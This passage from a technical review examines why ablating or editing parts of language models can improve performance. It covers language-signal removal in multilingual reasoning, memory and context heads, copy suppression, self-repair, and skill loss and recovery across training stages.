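To find the signal, they gave each model 7,500 mathematics problems in 11 languages. At each layer, they averaged the activations at the last token of the problem, which gives one vector per language. They put these vectors side by side in a matrix M and split it into two parts:

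M ≈ Mₐ1ᵀ + MₛΓᵀ.

Mₐ is a single vector that all the languages share, and 1 is a column of ones that repeats it for each language. The columns of Mₛ are the directions along which languages differ, at right angles to Mₐ, and Γ records how far each language lies along them. The researchers then changed each activation vector h in the prompt to

ĥ = h − λMₛMₛᵀh.

Here MₛMₛᵀh is the part of h that lies along the language directions, and λ is the share of it to remove. A language component of length 10 shrinks to 7 when λ is 0.3 and grows to 13 when λ is −0.3. λ was between 0 and 0.4 in the middle layers and between −0.4 and 0 in higher layers, where negative values strengthen the language component again so that the model still answers in the right language.

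They tested ten models on MGSM in 11 languages, on XWinograd (working out what a pronoun refers to) in five, and on M-MMLU (general knowledge) in eight.

| Model | MGSM | XWinograd | M-MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.4 → 58.5 | 65.1 → 70.2 | 52.6 → 56.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.8 → 70.8 | 68.1 → 74.0 | 61.3 → 63.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 68.1 → 69.7 | 70.0 → 73.4 | 58.1 → 61.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 79.6 → 80.0 | 83.1 → 84.8 | 71.2 → 71.7 |
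| Qwen-3-8B | 84.2 → 85.4 | 85.1 → 88.0 | 73.9 → 76.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.1 → 58.5 | 50.1 → 53.9 | 41.6 → 45.5 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 44.7 → 48.2 | 63.9 → 65.5 | 48.5 → 52.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.2 → 67.2 | 81.2 → 83.5 | 68.1 → 71.1 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 69.6 → 71.2 | 82.0 → 83.0 | 69.9 → 73.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 83.3 → 84.6 | 86.8 → 88.2 | 76.3 → 79.1 |

All 30 averages rose, but results in individual languages were less consistent. On MGSM, about one in seven combinations of model and language got worse. The largest fall was in Bengali, where Qwen-2.5-7B dropped from 67.6% to 64.4%, or eight problems. Some of the gains that look large also amount to only a few problems. For example, R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B doubled its score in Swahili by going from eight correct answers to 16.

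The consistency of the averages is less impressive than it looks, because Zhao and colleagues searched over values of λ "to find the best results", apparently on the test questions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) found that the code Zhao and colleagues released picks the best values separately for each language, though the published results may have come from a different version. Suppose that each setting changes the outcome on 16 of 250 problems, each equally likely to get better or worse. The net change would typically be about four problems in either direction, or 1.6 points. Picking the best of four independent settings would then produce an average gain of about 1.6 points even if the edit were useless, which is close to the average gain of 1.7 points on MGSM across the ten models.

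A second experiment is harder to explain this way. In three models, Zhao and colleagues varied λ over a wide range and found that accuracy on MGSM tended to rise as they removed more of the language signal and fall as they amplified it.

### Answers in the wrong language

Removing more of the signal lowers language fidelity, the share of responses in the same language as the question. When Zhao and colleagues removed a lot of it from QwQ-32B, accuracy in Thai rose by more than ten points, but fidelity fell from about 90% to below 40%. Models increasingly answered in English. Fidelity also dropped sharply when the researchers removed the signal in the upper layers, much as it did when Chen and colleagues blocked late experts. In their main results, Zhao and colleagues strengthened the signal in those layers, and fidelity mostly held steady or rose.

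Punglia and colleagues tested 37 versions of the edit on Qwen2.5-7B, applying each version's procedure to all 11 languages instead of choosing the best setting for each language. They also counted how many answers were both correct and in the language of the question.

| Version | Correct | In the right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Edit with the most correct answers | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
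| Edit with the most answers meeting both conditions | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The edit that seemed to help most therefore gave users fewer correct answers in their own language. Only three of the 37 edited versions beat the unedited model on the combined measure. The best one removed a single direction and gained 1.6 points, but the researchers chose and scored it on the same problems, and they acknowledge it needs a fresh test.

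Switching to English may also have raised accuracy simply by letting the model finish more of its responses. Punglia and colleagues cut off responses at 512 tokens, and the intact model reached that limit on 78.8% of Telugu problems. The same explanation usually takes fewer tokens in English.

### Is language separable from reasoning?

Zhao and colleagues conclude that language and reasoning are separable, and that language-specific signals interfere with reasoning. They compare this to the human brain, whose language areas stay largely inactive during reasoning tasks. But removing these signals may instead help by moving the model's activations towards those for the language in which it reasons best. In their plots, activations for other languages moved towards those for English after the edit. This happened even for Chinese in Qwen, a model trained heavily on both languages.

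Several experiments produced similar gains by moving a model towards English without removing anything. Punglia and colleagues left the activations unchanged and wrote the prompt's worked examples and answer cue in English or Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 1.8 points with English and 3.4 with Chinese, while fidelity fell by 65 and 95 points. In *Unlocking Multilingual Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs and LVLMs via Representation Engineering*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) added a vector pointing from the question's language towards English. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Japanese rose from 65.2% to 73.7%, but the share of answers in the right language, averaged over the languages tested, fell from 84.7% to 26.2%. Adding a second vector in a later layer, pointing back towards the original language, raised that share to 92.7% and left accuracy in Japanese at 71.2%.

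Chen and colleagues' results also support this explanation. Blocking a language's own experts in the middle layers didn't improve the model's performance in that language, but steering the router towards experts associated with English raised average accuracy in six other languages from 80.8% to 82.7%, with most of the gain coming from Swahili.

But a shift towards English can't explain everything, because Zhao and colleagues' edit also helped with questions already in English. On XWinograd, English scores rose in nine of the ten models. The average gain across all ten was 2.3 points in English, compared with 2.9 for all languages together. Separability would explain the English gains, but so would choosing λ on the test questions. Li and colleagues also found that moving activations away from English in early layers improved Qwen2.5-7B's scores in six of eight languages, although it lowered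 every score in a related vision-language model.

The edit also doesn't show that a model can reason without information about language. Since λ is at most 0.4, the edit shrinks the language signal without erasing it. Even when Punglia and colleagues removed the language directions completely, one layer at a time, a newly trained classifier could still identify the language more than 99.7% of the time.

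The shift towards English seems the better explanation for the gains that come with English answers. To distinguish it from interference, researchers could replace the language signal in Thai questions instead of shrinking it. They would set the part of each activation that lies along the language directions to zero, to its average for English, or to its average for Swahili. If the language signal merely interferes with reasoning, setting it to zero should help at least as much as substituting the English one. If the model benefits from being closer to its strongest language, the English signal should help most and the Swahili one should do harm. Changing the activations by the same amount in random directions would control for general disturbance. The researchers would need to choose all settings on separate problems and count an answer only if it is correct and in Thai.

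## Do parts of a model compete, so that silencing one frees another?

Competition between parts of a model is easiest to see when they favour different answers. A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, which is roughly the sum of what each head and MLP layer adds or subtracts. Suppose some heads add 3 to "Paris", others add 4 to "Rome", and the two logits are otherwise equal. The model answers "Rome", because a logit that is one higher makes a token about 2.7 times as likely. If a researcher switches off the heads that favour "Rome", the model answers "Paris" without learning anything new about Paris or needing any freed capacity.

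### Memory heads and context heads

In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) created a conflict by putting a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome," before each question about a capital city that a model already answered correctly. In the middle and later layers, they found memory heads, which favour the answer learned in training, and context heads, which favour the answer in the text.

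To find them, they used path patching, a method that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had introduced in *Interpretability in the Wild*. It measures what one head contributes while preventing the other heads from reacting:

1. Run the model on the original text and record every head's output.
2. Run it on a version in which a meaningless marker replaces "Rome", and record the outputs again.
3. Run it on the original text with every head held at its output from step 1, except the head under study, which gets its output from step 2.

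The head's score is how much step 3 reduces the lead of "Rome" over "Paris". A strongly positive score marks a context head. The researchers calculated a similar score for memory, then zeroed the heads that most hindered whichever source they wanted the model to use.

| Model | Answers from memory, before and after | Answers from the text, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 59.2% → 97.9% | 40.8% → 68.9% |
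| GPT-J | 37.5% → 93.3% | 62.5% → 99.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 46.3% → 98.1% | 53.7% → 97.4% |

Switching off one set of heads raised the share of answers from memory from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models, and switching off another set raised the share of answers from the text from 50.3% to 88.8%. By contrast, telling GPT-2 XL to rely on its memory reduced its answers from memory to 12.5%. The heads also affected answers to questions that weren't about capitals. With the same heads off, Llama 2's answers from memory rose from 18.8% to 73.7% on questions about official languages, while GPT-J's rose only from 54.0% to 58.9% on questions about countries.

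Whether these changes are improvements depends on which answer the test counts as right. The added statements about capitals are false, so relying on memory raises accuracy. In another test, Jin and colleagues gave the models retrieved passages, at least one of them relevant, and counted answers as correct if they matched the information in the passages. Switching off heads that hindered use of the text raised recall of the correct answers by 6.2% on average. Removing context heads to protect a model from false statements would probably make it worse at this second task.

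The shares in the table also can't show whether the model recalls facts any better, because almost every answer comes from either memory or the text, so when one share falls the other must rise. A fairer test is to ask the same kind of question with no false statement. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, ran this test with Jin and colleagues' method on six sets of factual questions, always counting the true answer as correct.

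| Model | No false text | One false sentence | A persuasive false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 78.1% → 61.2% | 11.3% → 41.1% | 0.2% → 42.4% |
| Llama 2 | 82.5% → 80.6% | 25.9% → 82.0% | 0.2% → 54.5% |
| Llama 3 | 78.7% → 80.7% | 11.0% → 78.1% | 0.4% → 39.2% |

The pruning seriously damaged Gemma's knowledge as a side effect. Its accuracy on questions about book authors fell from 73.0% to 33.3% when there was no false text to ignore. The two Llama models kept almost all their knowledge, so they seem to have become better at resisting false text with little loss, at least on factual questions. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't explore what else the pruning might harm.

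The same head can act as a "memory head" on one input and a "context head" on another. Li and colleagues found four heads in Gemma whose removal made the answer given in a false text more likely, by 0.11 to 0.18, when the text was one sentence long. When the text was a paragraph, removing two of those heads made that answer less likely, by 0.13 and 0.17. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) likewise found that most heads both promote and suppress tokens when a model lists several answers to a question.

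The benefits of removing individual attention heads do not add together when several are removed. With a false paragraph in the prompt, Gemma gave the true answer a probability of 0.03. Removing any one of ten heads raised this, to 0.12 in the best case. Removing the three with the largest individual benefits raised it to 0.24, but removing all ten raised it only to 0.14. Li and colleagues' explanation is that a head's role depends on its input, so removing an early context head can turn a later one into a memory head, which the pruning then removes too.

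They also report that switching off almost any layer's attention or MLP made the true answer more likely when the prompt contained a false paragraph. This is weaker evidence of competition than it seems. The true answer's probability of 0.03 could not fall much further, and almost any disturbance that made the model less certain of the false answer would raise that probability.

*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) reports similar competition in models that take images. When a picture contradicts common knowledge, a small set of heads in the upper layers favours what the picture shows, while MLP layers favour what the model learned in training.

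### Parts that oppose the leading answer

Memory heads and context heads each support their own answer. Other parts of a model mainly lower the score of whichever answer currently ranks highest.

Wang and colleagues found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right answer. They were studying how the model identifies which of two people receives an object. Given "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben handed a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". Three name mover heads attend to the right name and raise its score. Two negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10 (the first number is the layer), attend to the same name and lower its score. When the researchers used path patching to replace either negative head's contribution, the right name's lead over the other name grew. They guessed that these heads keep the model's predictions from being too confident, since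 a confident mistake produces a high loss in training.

GPT-2 small already gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of sentences on this task. Removing a negative head therefore had almost no room to improve accuracy, and mostly makes the model more confident in answers that were already correct.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, worked out what head 10.7 does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared, the head attends to that earlier appearance and lowers the word's score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and the head lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. A version of the head limited to this behavior reproduced 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head looks harmful on the names task because the right answer there is always a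 word that has already appeared, but removing it makes the model's predictions worse across ordinary text.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Earlier layers give a repeated word a lead over its only rival, and a suppressing head cuts that lead by 2 logits. On a names test, the repeated word is always right. Before suppression, it leads by 3 logits on four fifths of the questions and by 1 on the rest, so the head puts it 1 behind on the rest and the model gets those questions wrong. In ordinary text, the repeated word always leads by 3 before suppression, but it is right only 70% of the time.

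| | Head on | Head off |
|---|---|---|
| Names test: accuracy | 80% | 100% |
| Ordinary text: accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary text: probability given to the repeated word | 73% | 95% |
| Ordinary text: average loss | 0.61 | 0.95 |

With a lead of x, the repeated word's probability is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct word. Without the head, the model is 95% sure of answers that are right 70% of the time. Accuracy doesn't measure this overconfidence, so someone who checked only the two accuracy scores would conclude that removing the head did no harm. McDougall and colleagues' measurements of the real head are consistent with this example, since head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's overconfidence while most other heads increase it.

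Suppression can also help with names when the suppressed name is the wrong answer. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) looked for heads that lower the score of the repeated name, "Ben" in the example above, and found one in each of three models (160 million, 410 million and one billion weights). Replacing that head's output with an average weakened the model's preference for the right name. So whether a suppressing head helps or hurts a task depends on which word it suppresses.

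MLP layers can play a similar role. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that late MLP layers in a 7-billion-weight version of DeepMind's Chinchilla model often lower the score of the most likely token. Removing only this effect would make the model more confident in its top answer, whether right or wrong. It would correct a mistake only where the suppression had pushed the right answer out of first place.

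### How the rest of the model responds

When McGrath and colleagues ablated an attention layer that supported the model's answer, by replacing its output, a later attention layer often began to support the answer more strongly, and the late MLP layers suppressed it less. They called the first response the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. The two responses were strongest in the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score. The model had been trained without dropout, which switches off random parts during training and might be expected to teach a model to compensate in this way.

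Self-repair is the general name for such compensation. It means that the measured effect of an ablation combines the loss of a part with the response of everything after it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, separate them with

self-repair = (change in the token's score) − (change in the head's own contribution).

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. Self-repair has been found in several model families, but its size varied greatly from one token to the next. On some tokens it exceeded the head's whole contribution, so removing a head that had supported the right token raised that token's score.

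Part of the repair requires no response from other heads or MLPs. Just before a model calculates its scores, it divides the residual stream by a number S that reflects the stream's size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more. In the simplest case, where nothing else responds, the change in the right token's score is

(S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution.

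If the original score is 15 and the lost contribution is 0.5, a ratio S/S′ of 1.02 makes the score fall by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and a ratio of 1.04 makes it rise by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for 30% of self-repair. But it multiplies all the scores by nearly the same factor, so it can make a model more confident without changing which token scores highest, and a gain in accuracy must have another explanation.

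Copy suppression is another mechanism. When McDougall and colleagues removed GPT-2 small's three name mover heads, the negative heads had less to suppress, which accounted for 39% of the self-repair. Backup heads, which start copying the right name when the name movers are gone, also contributed. A search that removes one head at a time can easily miss backup heads. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads by the effect of removing each one, and the ranking scored 0.60 at picking out the eight known backup heads, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.94 when the name movers were removed first.

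### Gains from removing helpful heads

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) show in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* how much self-repair can distort the measured effect of removing heads. They removed heads that support the right name from six Pythia models, choosing the heads so that each model lost a similar contribution. They then repeated the removal with the main backup and copy-suppression heads held at their normal outputs, which blocks much of the repair. All figures are in logits, and the last two columns give the change in the right name's lead.

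| Weights | Contribution removed | Change in lead | Change with repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | +0.07 | −0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | +0.23 | −0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | +0.03 | −0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | −0.48 | −1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | −0.56 | −0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | −0.58 | −1.02 |

Removing heads that had been helping the three smallest models find the right name made those models favour it slightly more. Someone who saw only the ablation result would conclude that the heads were harmful. Gains like those Nguyen and colleagues found can therefore be real even if the removed heads did not oppose the right answer. Path patching could help show whether the heads opposed it, because it holds the other heads fixed.

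Larger models repaired less of the damage. One reason is that suppression initially reduced the right name's lead by about 25% in the smallest model but only 5% in the largest, so there was less suppression to remove. But Gupta and colleagues counted only two copy-suppression heads in each model. If larger models spread suppression over more heads, as they seem to do with the backup response, the decline may be smaller than it looks. The results also come from a single task that all six models did almost perfectly.

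Other work suggests that opposition remains common in models of 7 to 9 billion weights. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four such models whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. Instead of just deleting this main signal, the researchers varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information) to −1 (reversed), and measured how much other small components supported the right verdict. Each component's support E was close to a straight line,

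E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the support that doesn't depend on the main signal. If γ is negative, the component opposes the signal more as it gets stronger, and Ahmad and colleagues call it a counterweight. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 52 were counterweights, 16 reinforced it, and 13 showed no clear effect. They had picked components linked to words such as "true" and "false", so these proportions may not hold for the model as a whole.

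On this account, parts of the model were already opposing each other, and the apparent repair is that opposition weakening. This fits copy suppression well and challenges Rushing and Nanda's view that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. However, the experiment tested only one type of question, which is too little to settle the matter. It also used only statements the models had already judged correctly, so it can't show that removing an opposing part would correct mistakes.

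Whole layers also oppose each other. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer in roughly the first two thirds of the model tends to cancel part of what the previous layer wrote. This happens without any ablation. The pattern was absent early in training and grew stronger as training went on. It might help explain why removing a layer sometimes improves a score, but Patrawala and colleagues measured the directions of the layers' outputs, not how removing a layer affects task performance.

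### The Sprague effect

Neuroscientists knew of a similar effect long before transformers. Damage to the visual cortex on one side of the brain can cause blindness in half of the visual field. In 1966, James Sprague found that cats with this blindness partly regained the lost vision after he destroyed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure, on the opposite side. One proposed explanation is that the two sides of the brain normally inhibit each other. On this account, the first injury leaves the damaged side less able to counter inhibition from the other side, and the second injury reduces that inhibition.

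The comparison with language models holds only for the general idea that removing an inhibitor can release an ability. While a transformer computes a token, signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, so two heads can't inhibit each other as the two sides of a brain might. In the cat, the first lesion also made the remaining inhibition more harmful, so a second lesion helped. But in GPT-2 small, removing the name mover heads leaves the negative heads with less to suppress, so also removing the negative heads should help less than it would have in the intact model.

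## Why would training leave behind parts that hurt a task?

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, yet deleting some of them can reduce the error further. A part that hurts one task may remain because it helps another by more. Another possible reason is that developers usually train a model in several stages, and a later stage can spoil what an earlier one built. A model may also be too small to learn everything in its training text, so learning one thing crowds out another.

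### A compromise between two tasks

Nguyen and colleagues built two tasks that conflict in how they use one input. Each example is a list of three numbers, the first of which is always a random U, equal to 1 or −1. In task A, the second number is a random V, the third is zero, and the right answer is bV. In task B, the second number is zero, the third is a random W, and the right answer is aU + cW. The constants a, b and c are positive. U is therefore a distraction in task A, although it is useful in task B.

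Their model is one attention layer with three heads. They prove that its prediction is always a weighted sum of the inputs, w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which gives these average squared errors:

error on A = w₀² + (w₁ − b)²

error on B = (w₀ − a)² + (w₂ − c)²

Training can set w₁ to b and w₂ to c without harming either task, but the tasks conflict over w₀. Task A does best at w₀ = 0 and task B at w₀ = a. The tasks are equally common, so if a = 2, training minimises w₀² + (w₀ − 2)², which is lowest at w₀ = 1.

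| Model | w₀ | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Head carrying w₀ deleted | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Same head doubled | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

Deleting the head eliminates the error on task A, quadruples the error on task B and doubles the joint loss. No other value of w₀ has a lower average error than the trained one, so training did not fail. The last row shows that deletion helps only the task for which the coefficient is too large. Task B would gain from amplifying the same head.

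The example assumes that one head carries all of w₀. If each of the three heads supplied a third of it, deleting one would leave w₀ at 2/3 and reduce the error on task A only to 4/9. Nguyen and colleagues prove that training from small random weights concentrates each coefficient in one head.

The reason is that a head's contribution to a coefficient is roughly the product of four trained numbers when those numbers are small. Training changes each number at a rate proportional to the product of the other three. Suppose that all four equal x. While w₀ is still far below 1, x grows at the rate x³, so a head that starts at 0.02 initially grows eight times as fast as one that starts at 0.01. Solving the equation gives

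x(t) = x₀ / √(1 − 2x₀²t),

where x₀ is the starting value and t is the number of training steps times the learning rate. The head that starts at 0.02 shoots up as t approaches 1,250. By then, the other head has only reached 0.0115, and its contribution, x⁴, is less than two hundred-millionths. Once the faster head has brought w₀ to 1, there is no more error to reduce by changing w₀, so the slower head stops growing.

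Each coefficient is equally likely to end up in any head, independently of the other coefficients. A deletion is clean if the head that carries w₀ carries neither w₁ nor w₂, which has a probability of 2/3 × 2/3, or 4/9. Deleting that head eliminates the error on task A as long as it doesn't carry w₁, which has a probability of 2/3. If it carries w₂ but not w₁, though, the error on task B rises to 4 + c². If it carries w₁, the error on task A becomes b², which is an improvement only if b is less than 1.

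The theorem shows that perfect training can produce a harmful head, but it depends on restrictions that real models don't have. The features are fixed in advance, the heads can't mix them, and the training data is noiseless. More importantly, w₀ has to be the same in both tasks, even though the input reveals which task it belongs to, because the third number is zero only in task A. A model that could use this difference wouldn't need to compromise, because it would ignore U in task A and use it in task B. Language models routinely treat the same word differently in different contexts, so they can probably avoid many such conflicts.

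Training one model on several subjects often gives worse results than training a separate copy on each, which is some evidence that real models compromise between subjects. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (Ding, Xiong and Yang, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The jointly trained model scored 64.8 in mathematics and 48.6 in code, compared with 66.8 and 52.7 for models trained on that subject alone. In creative writing, it scored slightly higher than the specialist model. *One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and a smaller one in code. But a jointly trained model may also fall short because it was trained poorly, in which case a better compromise was possible.

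### Damage from later training

When developers train a model in stages, the later stages may not reward it for keeping its earlier skills. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order, and then on mathematics again.

| After training on | Mathematics | Code | Question answering | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
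| None of these | 43.19 | 29.57 | 60.64 | 82.44 |
| Code | 59.63 | 52.67 | 60.89 | 82.40 |
| Mathematics | 66.49 | 50.69 | 60.52 | 81.44 |
| Question answering | 59.90 | 50.99 | 62.34 | 81.79 |
| Writing | 57.66 | 50.47 | 62.34 | 86.52 |
| Mathematics again | 66.04 | 51.05 | 62.49 | 85.96 |

The mathematics score fell from 66.49 to 57.66 over the question-answering and writing stages, while the code score hardly changed. Most of the drop happened in the question-answering stage. The order of the stages matters, because a separate model that learned question answering first and mathematics second kept nearly all of its question-answering score.

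To find the harmful changes, Ding and colleagues scored each neuron in the MLP layers on how active it was in both subjects, how much the question-answering stage had changed it, and how far that change opposed the one that mathematics training makes. They then returned the highest-scoring neurons to their state before the question-answering stage, without further training.

Undoing the changes to 1.3% of units raised the mathematics score from 59.90 to 61.25, recovering 20.4% of the points lost during the training stage. Undoing the changes to a random 1.3% lowered the score slightly. When the researchers included attention weights and undid the changes to 9.8% of units, the score reached 63.68, recovering 57.4% of the loss. The question-answering score fell by only 0.13 points, so most of the harmful changes seem to have contributed little to what the stage was meant to teach.

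The paper reports no accuracy for undoing a random 9.8% of the changes. Undoing all of them would recover the whole loss, so undoing a random tenth might recover about a tenth of it, far less than 57.4%. It is less clear that opposition between the changes identifies the harmful neurons, because ranking neurons only by how active they were in both subjects also recovered 20.4%, as long as the number chosen in each layer stayed the same. The choice of layers may matter more than the choice of neurons within them. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

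### Slope and curvature

Ding and colleagues split the harm that later training does into two terms. Let L(θ) be the model's error in mathematics when its weights are θ. Let θ* be its weights at the end of the mathematics stage, and let δ be the change that later training makes to them. Now imagine moving the weights in a straight line from θ* to θ* + δ, and write φ(s) = L(θ* + sδ) for the error after a fraction s of the journey. The total change in error is the sum of the slope along the way:

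φ(1) − φ(0) = ∫₀¹ φ′(s) ds.

The slope at any point is the starting slope plus every change in slope since then:

φ′(s) = φ′(0) + ∫₀ˢ φ″(u) du.

A change in slope at point u affects the rest of the journey, which has length 1 − u. Substituting the second equation into the first therefore gives

change in error = φ′(0) + ∫₀¹ (1 − u) φ″(u) du.

The first term is the slope term, g·δ, where g is the gradient of the mathematics error at θ*. The second is the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, where H is an average of the loss curvature along the line, weighted toward its start.

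If the mathematics stage has nearly minimised the error, g is close to zero and the slope term is usually small. Most of the harm then comes from curvature. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 1, and later training moves each by 0.1. The first move adds ½ × 100 × 0.1², or 0.5, to the error, and the second adds 0.005. Undoing only the first move would remove 99% of the harm. Reversing a small share of the changes could therefore recover much of a lost skill.

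It also shows why comparing gradients can miss the problem. During joint training, the gradients for mathematics and question answering were nearly at right angles, so a small step that helped one should have had little effect on the other. Larger steps can still do harm because of curvature. Lin and colleagues tested such comparisons by training a model for one step on mathematics and then one on chat. Agreement between the two gradients correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the damage to mathematics. The degree to which the second step reversed the first step's changes to token probabilities was a better but still rough predictor, with a correlation of 0.40 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.69).

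The split into slope and curvature holds for any smooth error function, whatever caused the harm, so it doesn't show that curvature is responsible. Showing that would require measuring both terms along the line, which Ding and colleagues leave to future work. They did measure curvature at particular points in training. At the end of the mathematics stage, it was 4.5 times as high along the changes they later reversed as along a random set with the same number of units in each layer. By the end of the question-answering stage, it had become negative along those changes but was still positive along the random set. The early measurement supports their explanation, but the later one shows that curvature at a single point can be a poor estimate of the average.

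Retraining on mathematics gained 8.4 points in 135 steps, while the original mathematics stage gained 6.9 points in 180. Relearning was somewhat faster, but this doesn't show that most of the skill had remained intact.

### Facts that later training hides

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence that a skill can survive. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, they trained a small transformer on facts about two groups of invented people. Each group's answers, such as home towns, came from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from the second group's list. The model's recall of facts about the first group collapsed, partly recovered although none of those facts had reappeared, and then slowly declined.

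The collapse happens because questions of the same kind have similar internal representations. Early in the new training, the quickest way to reduce error is to shift all of these representations towards the list that contains the new answers. This raises the scores of those answers for the old questions too. Suppose "Boston" is the right answer to an old question and scores 3 logits higher than every city on the list of new answers. If the shift adds 4 logits to every city on that list, a wrong city now leads by 1. "Boston" still scores higher than the other cities on its own list, so the model has kept the fact even though it now answers wrongly.

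Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them and training reverses it. The interference depends on normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size, so a large shared shift shrinks the differences between facts. Small changes to individual facts accumulate and cause the slow decline. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the logits for each kind of question, the collapse disappeared but the slow decline remained.

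They found a similar collapse in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary language model, after training it on new facts about people or products. They then split the change in each weight matrix into components and removed only the largest. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, but it did more than undo the training. Once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it was equally accurate on the new ones.

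In this model, the old facts returned without any edit only when the new ones were arbitrary, such as an invented person's employer. They stayed hidden when the new facts were about real products and their makers. A possible explanation is that a product's type helps predict its maker, so the shared shift kept helping with the new facts and training did not reverse it. This isn't certain because, as Palit and colleagues point out, the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

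In *Spectral Unforgetting*, Abro and Tahir (2026) succeeded with nearly the opposite edit, keeping the largest components of each change and removing the small ones. They trained two models on seven tasks each and tested the trained models on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 fell by at least three points and 55 rose by at least three. The edit reversed 81% of the falls on average, and kept 73% of the rises and 97% of the score on the training task. They think the small components are mostly noise from training on random batches of examples.

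However, moving all the weights partway back to their original values reversed 76% of the falls, so removing the small components is not the only way to undo the harm. Its main advantage was that it kept more of the rises (73% against 56%). The two studies needn't contradict each other. Palit and colleagues used new facts whose answers all pushed the model in a similar direction, which would concentrate the harm in one large component. More varied training might spread it over many small ones.

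A partial recovery doesn't show what caused the damage. In *Less Loss, Fixed Weights*, Yang (2026) tried to repair 14 models that had become worse at predicting web text after further training. The repair gave each token a fixed bonus or penalty and made all the model's predictions more or less confident by one fixed amount. It recovered at most 36% of the loss, but it also recovered 29% in a simulation where the damage was random rather than caused by such a bias or change in confidence. This is why the random control in Palit and colleagues' experiment is important.

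Deleting changes can bring back a skill only if the model still has it. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) followed a network as further training made it stop using some of the rules of an artificial grammar. For a while, the network could relearn most of the lost rules much faster than an untrained network could learn them. After longer training, it lost its internal representations of the rules and nearly all of this advantage.

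### Too little room

Compromise and damage are more likely when a model has little capacity to spare. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, studied which tasks a small model fails to learn, even with unlimited data. In their simplified setting, each task depends on a list of features, and a model of width N has room for N features in total. A feature's strength is the amount by which learning it reduces the error on its task. They prove that the best model keeps the N features with the highest value of

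frequency of the task × strength of the feature.

Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the training data and a rare one 5%, and that each task has features with strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If a feature's value is its strength multiplied by its task's share of the data, the common task's first five features have values of 0.950, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038. The rare task's best feature has a value of 0.050, which ranks fifth overall, so a model learns nothing about the rare task unless it has room for at least five features.

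Deleting the common task's fourth feature from the smaller model would raise the average error by 0.059. It wouldn't immediately help the rare task, because nothing has filled the space. If further training used the space for the rare task's best feature, the average error would fall by 0.050, which is less than the deletion added. More training on the original data would eventually replace that feature with the deleted one. Limited room can therefore explain why forgetting sometimes helps a model learn something new, but not why switching off a head helps at once. Removing a part helps immediately only if that part was interfering with something the model already knows, for example because their directions overlap.

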